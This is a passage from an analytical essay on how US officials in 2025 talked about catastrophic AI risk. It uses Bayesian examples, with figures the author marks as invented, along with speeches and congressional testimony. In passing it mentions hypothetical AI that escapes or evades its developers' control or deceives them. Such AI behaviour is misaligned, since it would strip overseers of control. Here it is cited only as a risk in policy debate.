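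Hostile actions had the largest effect on the White House. In the models that included only senior Soviet officials' statements, one more hostile action eventually raised the number of White House documents expressing concern by about 12 to 15%, and one more private threat raised it by 5 to 8%. The estimate for a public threat was 2 to 3%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more than private ones in how threatening they were, which fits the idea that Soviet leaders were addressing several audiences.

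This is evidence about what persuaded the White House, which could have been wrong. Khrushchev's first ultimatum over Berlin, in November 1958, is an example. Katagiri and Min cite archival research describing it as "ninety percent improvisation", and Khrushchev apparently still hoped for a peaceful settlement. By March 1959, the acting US secretary of state was saying that the United States would have to threaten nuclear war.

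Observers can also misread actions that involve sacrifice or risk. In October 1973, Nixon's administration put American forces on high alert to show the Soviet Union that it was serious about the war in the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate. Similarly, a new AI testing programme might reflect officials' fear of what the models can do, or their wish to be seen doing something after bad press.

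In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo asked which evidence observers use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and American views of the Soviet Union during Ronald Reagan's second term.

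She found that political leaders relied heavily on vivid evidence, especially their impressions of the other side's leaders in face-to-face meetings. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped to change his view of Soviet intentions. Intelligence agencies mostly drew their conclusions from the adversary's weapons, which they had years of experience counting. Each group relied on the evidence it knew best, and people who study AI policy tend to do the same. A journalist may trust an impression of an official formed over dinner, while a think-tank analyst may trust a tally of executive orders.

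Prior beliefs also affected how observers read the evidence. The British diplomat Robert Vansittart already distrusted Germany and saw many of its actions between 1934 and 1939 as signs of hostile intent. Nevile Henderson, whose view of Germany was more favourable, discounted many of the same actions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist after Gorbachev had made several major concessions.

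Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right. But at least one of her examples suggests that private access to leaders does not reliably reveal their intentions. Neville Chamberlain repeatedly drew on Hitler's private assurances when judging what Hitler would do next.

### Weighing two pieces of evidence

Likelihood ratios help show how much an observer's conclusion depends on assumptions. Suppose an observer thinks an official is equally likely to have lowered their estimate of catastrophic AI risk or to have given that risk lower priority, and ignores other explanations of the official's behaviour for now. The observer then learns that the official dismissed fears about AI in a speech but conceded in a policy document that AI could cause grave harm. The probabilities below are invented.

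| Evidence | Probability under lowered estimate | Probability under lowered priority | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissive remark | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Concession of danger | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 on the lowered-estimate explanation, a probability of 50%. The dismissive remark multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 60%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, the concession then multiplies the odds by 0.25, lowering them to 0.375 to 1, and the probability falls to about 27%.

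The concession is stronger evidence of what an official believes because a disbeliever is less likely to make it. Most officials would make the dismissive remark whether or not they believed in the risk, so it is weak evidence of their beliefs.

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes one thing in the original example.

| What changes | Probability of lowered estimate |
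| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27% |
| The observer starts out 80% sure of lowered estimate | 60% |
| Loyalty makes the dismissive remark equally likely (0.9) under both explanations | 20% |
| The concession is boilerplate, equally likely (0.4) under both explanations | 60% |
| An official who accepts the danger avoids contradicting the speech, so the concession has probability 0.2 under lowered priority | 43% |
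| The official makes five independent dismissive remarks | 65% |

The last row is probably the easiest to misuse. Five dismissive remarks outweigh one concession only if each remark is independent evidence of what the official thinks. If the official read from the same talking points every time, the five remarks count as one and the answer is still 27%. The same applies to remarks by five officials who are all trying to anticipate the president.

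A concession is weaker evidence of lowered priority if the observer searched many speeches to find it. Suppose the official gives ten speeches, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a concession under lowered estimate and a 40% chance under lowered priority. An observer who searches all ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one concession under lowered estimate and a chance of over 99% under lowered priority. If the observer initially gives lowered estimate a 50% probability, learning only that the search succeeded reduces it to about 40%. A concession in a single randomly chosen speech would have reduced it to 20%.

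If the observer reads all ten speeches and finds exactly one concession, the evidence points the other way. An official who accepts the danger should have conceded it about four times. Exactly one concession is nearly ten times as likely under lowered estimate, so its probability rises to about 91%. A striking quotation can therefore mislead someone who doesn't know how much the official said without conceding anything. (People who collect dismissive quotations can make the same mistake in reverse.)

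The example has also left out the other explanations from the previous section. Suppose the observer adds narrowed risk and starts by giving each of the three explanations a one-third chance. An official with a narrowed view might mock the idea of losing control of AI in a speech and concede the danger of bioweapons in a document. If the dismissive remark has probability 0.8 under this explanation and the concession 0.5, the probabilities become:

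- 12% for lowered estimate
- 33% for lowered priority
- 55% for narrowed risk.

The evidence that seemed to show officials ranking AI risk lower fits better with their believing in a narrower range of risks. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know which danger the official dismissed and which one they conceded, and a quotation about "AI risk" in general doesn't identify either.

### When a government has no single belief

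Policies usually come from several people, and a group can reach a decision that doesn't follow from any coherent view of the risk.

Suppose three officials are about to vote on whether to adopt a safeguard. They agree that the government should adopt it if and only if the risk is serious and the safeguard works.

| | Is the risk serious? | Does the safeguard work? | Should the government act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
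| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent. But the majority says that the risk is serious, that the safeguard works, and that the government should do nothing.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. They considered rules that combine individual judgments on connected questions like these, handle any consistent set of individual views, give everyone equal influence, and settle every question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question. No such rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

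B rejected the safeguard because B doubted that it would work, and C rejected it because C thought the risk was low. None of the officials gave the risk low priority. But a report of their majority views would describe a serious risk and an effective safeguard, so an outsider who saw that the government had still declined to act could easily conclude that it had given the risk low priority.

The outcome also depends on the voting procedure. If the officials vote directly on whether to act, the safeguard fails by two votes to one. If they vote separately on the risk and the remedy and accept the conclusion that follows from those votes, they adopt the safeguard, although two of the three oppose it. Neither result reveals what "the government" believes about the risk, because the officials' beliefs are the same in both cases.

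A change of staff can also reverse a policy without anyone changing their mind. If C resigns and someone who agrees with A takes over, the vote becomes two to one in favour of acting.

Administrations don't usually make policy by majority vote. They can avoid List and Pettit's problem by giving up equal influence and letting the president decide. The policy would then follow from the president's view, if he had one. But Ball's account of the hiring questions suggests that staff sometimes have to act on their best guess about what Trump would want. On a technical question that has never reached him, such as how likely a model is to evade its developers' control, official policy could rest on their guess at an opinion he has never formed.

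## What did officials say in public about whether the danger is real?

Senior officials talked about AI often in 2025, but they seldom said how likely they thought a catastrophe was. When they brought up danger or safety, they usually asserted one of four things:

- Catastrophe is improbable.
- Other aims, such as beating China, matter more.
- Regulation would not help, or would do more harm than good.
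- The people who warn about AI have bad motives.

Only a claim that catastrophe is improbable is direct evidence that an official has lowered their estimate of the risk. An official who thinks catastrophe is 10% likely can sincerely say that China matters more, that a reporting rule would be useless, or that a chief executive wants rules to hold back smaller rivals. But all four claims sound dismissive, so a listener can easily mistake the last three for disbelief.

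### Vance in Paris

In *Remarks*, his speech to the AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vance (2025) made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. Catastrophic risk was not among them, but he mentioned danger or safety several times.

| What Vance said | What he was asserting |
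| --- | --- |
| People at such conferences are often "too risk averse", and AI calls for the opposite | Other aims matter more |
| "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" | Other aims matter more |
| The administration wants to avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime" | Regulation does harm |
| When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask who benefits | People who warn have bad motives |
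| The US will stop adversaries getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people" | Some AI is dangerous in the wrong hands |

Vance did not call a catastrophe unlikely in any of these remarks. The line about hand-wringing, which Newton cites as a sign that officials thought the fears overblown, came in a passage about electricity. Vance had just complained that allied countries were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids, and he then said that power plants and chip factories would win the AI future. Someone who took AI risk seriously could agree with that claim about how to win the AI race.

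Vance came closest to a forecast when he talked about work. He told the summit that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about the fear of replacing workers "really miss the point". Most loss-of-control scenarios involve AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so someone who rules that out should think those scenarios improbable. But Vance was reassuring people about their jobs, as politicians tend to, and may not have been thinking about the limits of the technology.

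Vance's remark about incumbents is an argument for discounting warnings from AI executives. As an invented example, suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and then hears the head of an AI company warn about it. If executives would give that warning 80% of the time when a catastrophe was coming and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should raise the estimate to about 7.5%. If they would give it 80% of the time either way, because regulation suits them, the estimate should stay at 2%. So Vance's suspicion, if right, justifies ignoring the warning but not lowering the estimate below 2%. It also gives little reason to discount warnings from academics, who don't stand to gain market share.

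Vance was more willing to talk about danger from AI when foreign governments were using it. He said that authoritarian governments had used AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse". He evidently thought that AI could be powerful enough for foreign governments to threaten Americans with it, but he did not suggest that a model might act against the people who built it.

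Near the end he conceded that he didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters" and the focus now had to be on opportunity, according to RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), an admiring account on a conservative news site. This is an almost explicit statement of priority. It is weak evidence that he believed in a serious risk, because a speaker who thought the concerns were mostly nonsense might have added the same line out of courtesy to his hosts.

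### Vance in Rome

Vance talked about his worries at more length that May, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him at the US embassy in Rome. Most of the interview was about immigration, but *AI #117*, by thezvi, quotes much of what Vance said about AI.

Vance was not very worried about AI's effect on jobs. He argued that cash machines hadn't wiped out bank tellers, and he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" from AI. He worried more about "pretty much everything noneconomic", and most about loneliness. He feared that millions of teenagers would grow attached to chatbots designed to keep them talking and would then find human company disappointing. He thought AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" in this respect.

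He then said people could "wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity", in which nobody's bank account was safe and AI had disrupted communications in space. He ended this answer with "So, yeah, I'm worried about this stuff."

In context, "this stuff" most naturally refers to hacking and sabotage, though someone who sees only that last sentence may think Vance was admitting a fear of human extinction. A world without cybersecurity could still be catastrophic, and Mythos made that danger vivid a year later, so Vance deserves some credit for naming it. But he had not mentioned bioweapons or an AI that escapes its developers' control.

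Vance added that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", which thezvi identifies as *AI 2027*. In this scenario, published the month before, AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly while the United States and China race. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Vance didn't tell Douthat whether he found it convincing. He probably rejected its timetable, since he had just predicted slow change, at least in the economy. But if he read it, he knew the case for loss-of-control risk, so ignorance of that case can't explain his later choices.

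Douthat next asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know". He wondered whether China would pause too. If it didn't, he said, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Douthat asked Vance to suppose that the danger had already appeared, which comes close to the hypothetical question that would separate belief from priority. Vance still would not say that the government could stop, and he gave China as the reason. He may have meant that a pause by one country would leave the danger in place, which is the doubted-remedy explanation. Or he may have meant that losing to China would be at least as bad as the danger itself, which is closer to lowered priority. His answer tells us very little about how likely he thought the danger was, because the question asked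 him to assume it.

The question was also flawed, because Douthat asked what the government could do, not what Vance would want it to do. thezvi read Vance's reply as an opening bid to accept a pause if one was needed and China joined in. That reading seems generous, because Vance raised the problem of China but didn't offer to solve it, for instance by proposing talks.

Vance said that the US government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that he was praying Pope Leo would provide it. The Catholic News Agency (2025) also reported that he was looking to the Pope for guidance. The Vatican can speak with authority about loneliness and family life but cannot inspect a model or stop a company from releasing one, which again suggests that loneliness and family life were what troubled Vance most.

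Vance sounded much more worried in Rome than in Paris. *AI 2027* came out in between, so his estimate of the danger may have risen during 2025. But in Paris he was trying to talk foreign governments out of regulating American companies, and in Rome he was answering a sympathetic interviewer's questions on a day when he had spoken to the Pope. He could easily have sounded that different without changing his beliefs. thezvi had the impression that Vance wasn't giving his real opinions in the first half of the interview but was by the time he got to chatbots.

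### Sacks and the runaway model

Sacks came closest of these officials to saying that catastrophe was improbable. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" about AI, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* gives his reasons:

- Five big American companies were competing to build the best models, and no single one had ended up with all the power.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost.
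- Many specialized applications were likely to share the work with general-purpose models, so a single superintelligence would not capture all the value.
- AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function". People still had to decide what a model should aim at, prompt it and check what it produced.

Sacks was mostly talking about concentration of power, the narrative in which a leading model pulls away from all the others and its owner, or the model itself, ends up in charge. Strong competition makes that less likely. But it doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, and may increase it, because a cheap open model with most of the capability of the best ones is available to terrorists as well as start-ups. Its developer can't recall it or stop people from removing its safeguards.

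Sacks's remark about objectives bears more directly on loss of control. If models never choose their own aims, the argument that an AI could turn on its makers is missing an important step. The usual reply is that a model can do great harm while pursuing an aim somebody gave it, if it uses means that person never imagined and wouldn't have allowed. Sacks was also describing the models of August 2025, and in the same post he conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

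Most of the people Sacks was criticizing had not predicted a runaway model by the summer of 2025. *AI 2027* puts the dramatic part of its story in 2027. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a runaway model will eventually appear. They think close competition in August 2025 is 90% likely if no such model is ever coming and 80% likely if one is, since it would probably not have broken away yet. Seeing close competition should then lower their estimate from 10% to about 9%. If they had instead expected a future winner to be well ahead by then, they might have thought close competition only 30% likely if a runaway model was coming, and their estimate should fall to about 3.6%. Sacks wrote as though doomers had predicted such an early lead.

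Axios warned that today's leading companies may lose to one that doesn't exist yet, and gave Google as a precedent. Google entered the search engine market when it already looked settled, then dominated it. The same history also suggests that a market with several strong competitors can end up with only one.

The August post is good evidence that Sacks thought one route to catastrophe was unlikely at the time. It doesn't show what he thought of AI-aided bioweapons.

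A few months earlier, in the spring, Sacks was on an episode of the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts, where the speakers conceded more. They spent much of their time attacking Anthropic and the wider AI safety movement, but according to a hostile write-up, they also agreed several times that AI posed an existential risk. They said events had discredited the fears aired at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, but accepted that the risks were real and simply hadn't arrived. One speaker put the chance of China winning the AI race at 30% and the existential risk lower.

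This is limited evidence of Sacks's view. The write-up relies on a transcript that mostly doesn't identify the speakers, so the 30% comparison can't be attributed to him. The write-up records no real disagreement among the participants, which makes it a little more likely that he went along with the concessions, but people often let remarks pass on podcasts. "Lower than 30%" could also mean 29% or 0.1%. And the speakers seem at times to have used "existential" to mean AI's effect on jobs, which is a different subject.

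If Sacks did share the view that the danger was real but that losing to China was more likely, he took the danger seriously and ranked it lower because he thought it less probable. Whether that is a good argument depends on how bad each outcome would be, and human extinction would be much worse than losing to China.

Sacks's own posts from about that time are mostly about other people's motives. After Barack Obama shared a warning about AI and jobs, Sacks told Republicans that it was "part of an influence operation" by billionaires who fund left-wing causes. He described "Global AI Governance" as a "massive power grab by the bureaucratic state and globalist institutions". In the same post he wrote that "it's fine to be concerned about a technology as transformational as AI", so long as people didn't repeat the billionaires' claims uncritically, but he said almost nothing about what he thought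 AI could do.

The speakers on the spring podcast warned of an "Orwellian" future in which the government controls AI and uses it to control everyone else. Sacks later said the main danger of AI was that it could be "Orwellian", distorting information to serve whoever is in power. This worry fits with his August post, where he welcomed the lack of "centralized control". It may also count as a catastrophic risk, since a government that could use AI to stay in power permanently would do enormous harm.

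Someone with this fear could oppose a safeguard even if it cost nothing. In the earlier example, with the loss set at 10,000, a safeguard that removed a tenth of the loss-of-control risk was worth 10. Suppose the official also thinks the safeguard would give the state more power over AI, and so raise the chance of an equally bad AI-backed tyranny by 0.2 percentage points. That added risk counts as a loss of 20, so the safeguard does a net harm of 10. The official rejects it while still thinking that losing control is as likely as before and matters as much. This is an extreme form of doubting the remedy. In public it would sound much like disbelief, because the official would be attacking the same rules and people that a disbeliever would.

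### Kratsios on fear

Kratsios talked more about fear than about danger. He told an audience in Austin on 14 April 2025 that the Biden administration had been "led by a spirit of fear rather than promise" (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*). This resembles the complaint about an "atmosphere of fear" that Newton quotes, but in Austin he was discussing technology policy as a whole. He named AI three times, always in a list with something else, such as quantum computing, aerospace or the electricity grid.

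Kratsios also gave a motive for the fear, saying that the "old regime" wanted "to protect its managerial power from the disruptions of technology". Calling people fearful usually implies that they fear too much, but he didn't say which of their fears was excessive. His listeners could have thought of rules on nuclear power or supersonic aircraft, both of which he brought up.

The speech may reveal more through its main theme, that progress had slowed since the middle of the twentieth century. Large language models "astonish us", Kratsios said, but progress today "pales in comparison to the huge leaps of the 20th century". Someone who thinks technology is moving too slowly probably doesn't expect AI to slip out of human control within a few years. This is indirect evidence that he considered the risk low, but it doesn't support a confident conclusion, because the occasion required a call to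 build faster.

The dangers Kratsios did name came mainly from China. In Austin he called for strict export controls to keep the best American technology away from competitors, and for closer protection of research and infrastructure. He told Statecraft (2025) in October that the administration was still limiting adversaries' access to the most advanced chips. He thought the United States had "the next year or two" in which it could be the only powerful supplier of chips, models and applications together. On that view, a year's delay would waste most of the opportunity, so even an official who was fairly worried about AI might reject a safeguard that caused such a delay.

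In the same interview he called Biden's AI order "disastrous". In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he described the administration's attitude as "not with fear, but with responsible boldness". These remarks state priorities or criticize regulation, and none contains an estimate of the risk.

The priorities may not have been Kratsios's own. In a conference conversation in May 2025, published by the Milken Institute (2025), he said that "when the President says we must win in artificial intelligence", his office works out how each agency can help "achieve the President's mission". From this we can learn what Trump wants, but very little about how Kratsios himself sees the danger.

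### Trump

Trump's own theme in 2025 was winning, but he also acknowledged danger. In his September speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he proposed using AI to help verify that countries were obeying the ban on biological weapons. He told the assembly that people were saying AI could be one of the great things ever, "but it also can be dangerous".

The president didn't say how dangerous AI could be, or in what way, and it isn't clear whether he was giving his own opinion or still reporting what other people were saying. Raising the subject in a speech about biological weapons suggests that he didn't think the danger was imaginary. But it doesn't show that he believed AI could cause a catastrophe, because nearly everyone accepts that AI can be dangerous in some sense, including people who expect nothing worse than more convincing scam emails.

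### Whether they had been more worried before

Vance left a fairly clear record of his views on AI safety warnings before he took office. In a 2024 profile for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nicholas Welch quotes him at a Senate hearing that July, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. Vance said that the heads of large technology companies would come and talk about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and ask Congress to regulate quickly. He worried that rules made under this pressure would favour the companies that were already ahead. He made the same argument in Paris seven months later, so winning office doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the warnings.

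Vance had responded similarly to warnings about the climate. He said that people who think climate change will end the planet are "not serious" about cleaning it up, because serious people would build nuclear plants and deal with China. Welch observed that Vance used China as a "litmus test" for policy questions generally, so he was following his usual habit when he answered Douthat's question about a pause by asking what China would do. Because Vance talked about climate change this way too, his dismissive remarks about AI safety are weaker evidence of a judgment specific to AI.

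Trump had sounded more alarmed before he returned to office. In a Fox Business interview in February 2024, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there", and gave the example of a fake video of him endorsing a product. If he meant that literally, his milder words at the United Nations might be a sign that he had come to see AI as less dangerous. But he may have been just as worried about fake videos in 2025, and may not have thought much about AI-aided bioweapons or loss of control in either year.

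In his August post, Sacks treated the doomers' failed prediction as other people's mistake and didn't present himself as having once shared it. Events had apparently confirmed his existing view, or at least hadn't changed it.

Kratsios told the Senate that the United States had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020, during Trump's first term, but that its closest competitors had begun to catch up by 2024. If he believed that, he would have had more reason to avoid delay in 2025 than in 2020, whatever he thought of the danger.

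## What did officials tell Congress?

Congressional hearings can cover topics that officials leave out of their speeches, because members choose the questions. Kratsios was the only witness at two hearings on the AI Action Plan, before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 10 September 2025 and a House Science subcommittee on 14 January 2026. None of the 14 senators and 22 representatives who questioned him asked how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was, and he never volunteered an estimate.

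### How testimony differs from a speech

Executive branch witnesses normally bring a prepared statement, which their agency has first sent to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. OMB consults other agencies and checks that the text agrees with the president's policies, so the final version is good evidence of the administration's position but much weaker evidence of what the witness thinks. For example, Kratsios used the phrase "responsible boldness" in his prepared statement to the Senate and again in the House four months later (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026), but the repetition is almost no further evidence of his own views.

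Witnesses also commit a crime if they knowingly give false information about a material fact to a congressional committee's investigation or review, even when they aren't under oath. This should make officials careful about factual claims, such as whether an agency has tested a particular model, but it does less to keep them honest about their beliefs. If a witness said "I think the risk is small", a prosecutor would have to prove that he thought otherwise. Witnesses can also avoid stating a false opinion by not giving one.

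That leaves the questions, which are the main advantage of testimony over a speech. But members usually get five minutes each, and a practised witness can fill them without stating a belief. Kratsios had several ways of doing so:

- He offered to cooperate. Senator John Thune asked in writing whether Congress must set basic rules for AI. Kratsios replied that he looked forward to working on any legislation that promoted American leadership.
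- He referred members elsewhere. Representative Valerie Foushee asked three questions about what the administration meant by "truthful" AI output, and each time he pointed her to an OMB memo.
- He described a process. After his confirmation hearing in February 2025, Senator Edward Markey asked how OSTP would protect people from harmful effects of AI. Kratsios answered that the president had ordered an action plan. The same sentence about the plan appears in five consecutive answers to Markey in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025).

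He used these techniques on subjects unrelated to catastrophe, including government contracts for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. A vague answer about AI risk is therefore weak evidence that he was hiding a view on it.

### CAISI and testing frontier models

Kratsios's support for testing the most capable models seemed to weaken over the year. In February 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether he supported standards and testing for "the most advanced AI models". He said yes, in general, provided they didn't impose "excessive regulatory burdens".

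After the September hearing, Cantwell asked Kratsios to commit to putting CAISI into law so that it could develop voluntary standards and test facilities for frontier models in relation to national security. In his written reply, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), he promised to work with her on legislation and discussed test facilities for fields such as agriculture, transport and healthcare, but he mentioned neither CAISI nor frontier models. At the hearing, Senator Todd Young had asked for his help with a bill to authorize CAISI's work on voluntary standards. Kratsios said he would love to work on it, but he didn't name CAISI then or anywhere else in the record.

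He did mention CAISI in January, when he told the House subcommittee that it was "a very important part of the larger AI agenda". He said the administration had taken a big step by turning a safety institute into one for standards and innovation. He wanted CAISI to concentrate on the traditional strengths of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for industry. In an opening statement published by the House Science Committee, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, instead praised CAISI for evaluating frontier models and assessing the national security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

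Later in the hearing, Representative Sarah McBride asked about a bill for standard documents describing AI models, which she compared to nutrition labels. Kratsios replied that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He said most businesses would use smaller models adapted to a particular job, and that NIST could do more good by working out how to measure those.

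Kratsios's complaint that people were testing the most capable models too much is probably the most revealing remark in either hearing. Those models would likely be the first able to help with a bioweapon or evade human control, so an official who feared these dangers and gave them high priority would be unlikely to make that complaint. But we can't tell from it whether Kratsios doubted the danger or just cared more about getting AI into hospitals and banks. He was also answering a question about helping ordinary users trust AI, so he may not have been thinking about national security tests at all.

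Kratsios's exchange with Senator John Hickenlooper in September suggests a third possibility, that he doubted the tests. Hickenlooper asked how advanced the field of AI evaluation was, and Kratsios said it was "certainly not advanced enough". He said his "number one priority" for NIST would be the science of measuring models, and complained that people rush to discuss what to test for before anyone knows how to test for it. If he is right, making companies test their models now would do little to reduce the risk. But he also can't have been relying on test results as evidence that the models were safe.

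Kratsios also had a political objection to the old system. He told Senator Eric Schmitt that the Biden administration had wanted only a handful of companies to build large language models, so that the government could control them through standards set at NIST. That belief would give him a reason to distrust frontier testing regardless of how dangerous he thinks the models are.

### Questions about severe risks

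Members at the Senate hearing came close to raising catastrophic AI risk three times. The subcommittee's chairman, Ted Budd, asked what the downside would be if other countries didn't adopt American AI. Kratsios said "the threat we face" was that developers around the world would build on an adversary's models and chips. Budd had asked about that danger specifically, so the answer doesn't show how Kratsios would rank it against others.

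Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked how he would use a biopharmaceutical institute in her state to meet the Action Plan's goals on biosecurity. He said that biosecurity was important and that several agencies could already test language models for such problems. He then turned to what he called the more important point, AI's potential for breakthroughs in biology. He evidently thought AI could be misused in biology, but he spent most of his answer on the benefits.

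Senator Amy Klobuchar quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had written that nobody could know whether AI was leading us "to heaven or hell". She then asked about deepfakes and about chatbots that harm children. Most of the other senators asked about more immediate matters, such as electricity bills, copyright, and political bias in chatbots.

In a written answer to Hickenlooper, who had asked about research into detecting AI-generated content, Kratsios cited a White House memo on research priorities for "interpretability, controllability, and adversarial robustness". These mean understanding how models work, keeping them under control, and making them resistant to attack. He cited the same three topics in an answer about security. Kratsios might have left out controllability if he thought loss of control was nonsense, but companies also want controllable models for commercial reasons, and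 he may have copied the phrase from the memo.

Questions at the House hearing were more direct. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, asked about the H200, an Nvidia chip the administration had just agreed to let China buy in limited numbers. He asked whether people could use it to design nuclear weapons, bioweapons or nerve agents, and what Kratsios planned to do about that. Kratsios replied that China already had chips capable of such work. He agreed with Foster that the United States shouldn't support these activities, and said that adversaries' existing chips "are being used for" them.

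Kratsios accepted the misuse risk but argued that withholding one more chip would hardly reduce it, which is a clear example of the doubted-remedy explanation. Foster replied that "more is better", meaning that extra chips would still help a weapons programme. They disagreed about how much good the restriction would do, though an official who wanted the sales for other reasons would also have found Kratsios's argument convenient.

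Representative George Whitesides came closest to asking Kratsios what he believed when he asked, "How do you perceive the risk of recursive self-improvement?", meaning AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Whitesides also mentioned growing concern about superintelligent systems and said it was probably irresponsible not to have a plan.

Kratsios said the government should fund researchers working on those issues. He opposed regulating "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way", and thought such regulation could do more harm than good. Whitesides said "We'll see" and added that the future of the human race was at stake. He spent his remaining time on cuts to science funding.

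In this answer Kratsios accepted a light safeguard and rejected a more burdensome one. Officials with several different combinations of beliefs and priorities would do the same. The word "hypothetical" suggests a low estimate of the risk, but he was describing the state of the evidence and didn't say the harms were unlikely. A person can think an unproven harm has a 5% chance of happening. He also indicated that somebody would have to demonstrate the harm to change his mind.

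That standard is hard to apply to a catastrophe such as human extinction, because the rule would have to be in place before the first case. Tests could supply partial proof, for example by showing that a model deceives its developers or can improve its own code without help. But less than an hour earlier, Kratsios had complained about the emphasis on evaluating frontier models, which is one of the main ways to get that proof. His two answers are compatible if he trusts research more than routine testing. If he doesn't, he was discouraging the work most likely to produce the evidence he asked for.

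Representative Don Beyer returned to the subject at the end of the hearing. He warned that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow" and said that people should be anxious when some of the best computer scientists are anxious. But he didn't ask Kratsios to respond, and moved on to the administration's attempt to override state AI laws.

### Silence as evidence

Kratsios did not say that AI could cause a catastrophe, but this is evidence of a lowered estimate of the risk only if he would probably have said so had he believed it. He probably wouldn't have said so in a prepared statement, because the statement was meant to promote the Action Plan and other officials could have removed an alarming sentence.

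Suppose 95% of officials who had lowered their estimate of the risk would leave catastrophe out of such a statement, and so would 85% of those who accepted the danger but gave it lower priority. (These figures and those in the table are invented.) If a statement leaves catastrophe out, an observer who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of a lowered estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 53%.

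Silence in reply to a direct question is more interesting, because it can be evidence for or against belief in the risk. If Kratsios thought runaway AI was very unlikely, he could easily have said so when Whitesides asked, and it would have helped his case against regulation. The table shows how an official might respond to such a question, and what an observer who started at 50% should conclude from each response.

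| Reply | Probability under lowered estimate | Probability under lowered priority | Observer's new probability of lowered estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says the danger is improbable | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Gives no view of how likely it is | 55% | 65% | 46% |
| Says the danger is serious | 5% | 30% | 14% |

With these numbers, Kratsios's giving no view is very slight evidence that he accepted the danger. A small change in the assumptions would reverse that, such as assuming that cautious doubters almost never commit themselves in front of Congress. His reply also falls somewhere between the first and second rows, because he spoke of "hypothetical harms". The hearings therefore do little to settle whether officials stopped believing in the risk or ranked it lower, and the members are partly responsible. The House Science Committee's five overarching questions for its hearing were all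 about carrying out the Action Plan or passing laws to support it.

Intelligence leaders address danger more directly in their annual threat assessment to Congress. In the March 2025 edition, the agencies discussed AI largely as a contest with China. They judged that China wanted to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its military probably planned to use language models for deception, such as fake news and impersonation. Like Vance in Paris, they were willing to say that AI could be dangerous in an adversary's hands.

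Threat assessments mostly cover foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. An American model that escaped its developer's control would not fit easily into those categories, even if the agencies were worried about it. If the 2025 or 2026 edition omitted that danger, the omission would be weak evidence that intelligence officials had considered it and thought it improbable.

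## What do the safety measures kept in the AI Action Plan show?

In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, the White House admitted more about the dangers of AI than administration officials usually did in speeches or before Congress. Three parts of the plan, on testing frontier models, biosecurity, and research into understanding and controlling AI, deal with dangers that could become catastrophic. Each part gives a short explanation and then recommends actions for named agencies.

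### What the Plan recommends

In its section on frontier models, the AI Action Plan says that leading AI models "may pose novel national security risks" in the near future, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommends that CAISI test frontier models for these risks in partnership with the developers and check whether adversaries' AI systems contain backdoors. It also recommends that CAISI and other agencies recruit leading AI researchers.

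"May" fits almost any probability, so an official who put the chance at 1% could accept the sentence as easily as one who put it at 50%. But the drafters accepted that American models could be dangerous, whereas the dangers Vance described in Paris mostly involved foreign governments using AI.

The AI Action Plan warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommends requiring every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers. It calls for the government to enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also recommends that OSTP help suppliers share data about suspicious customers.

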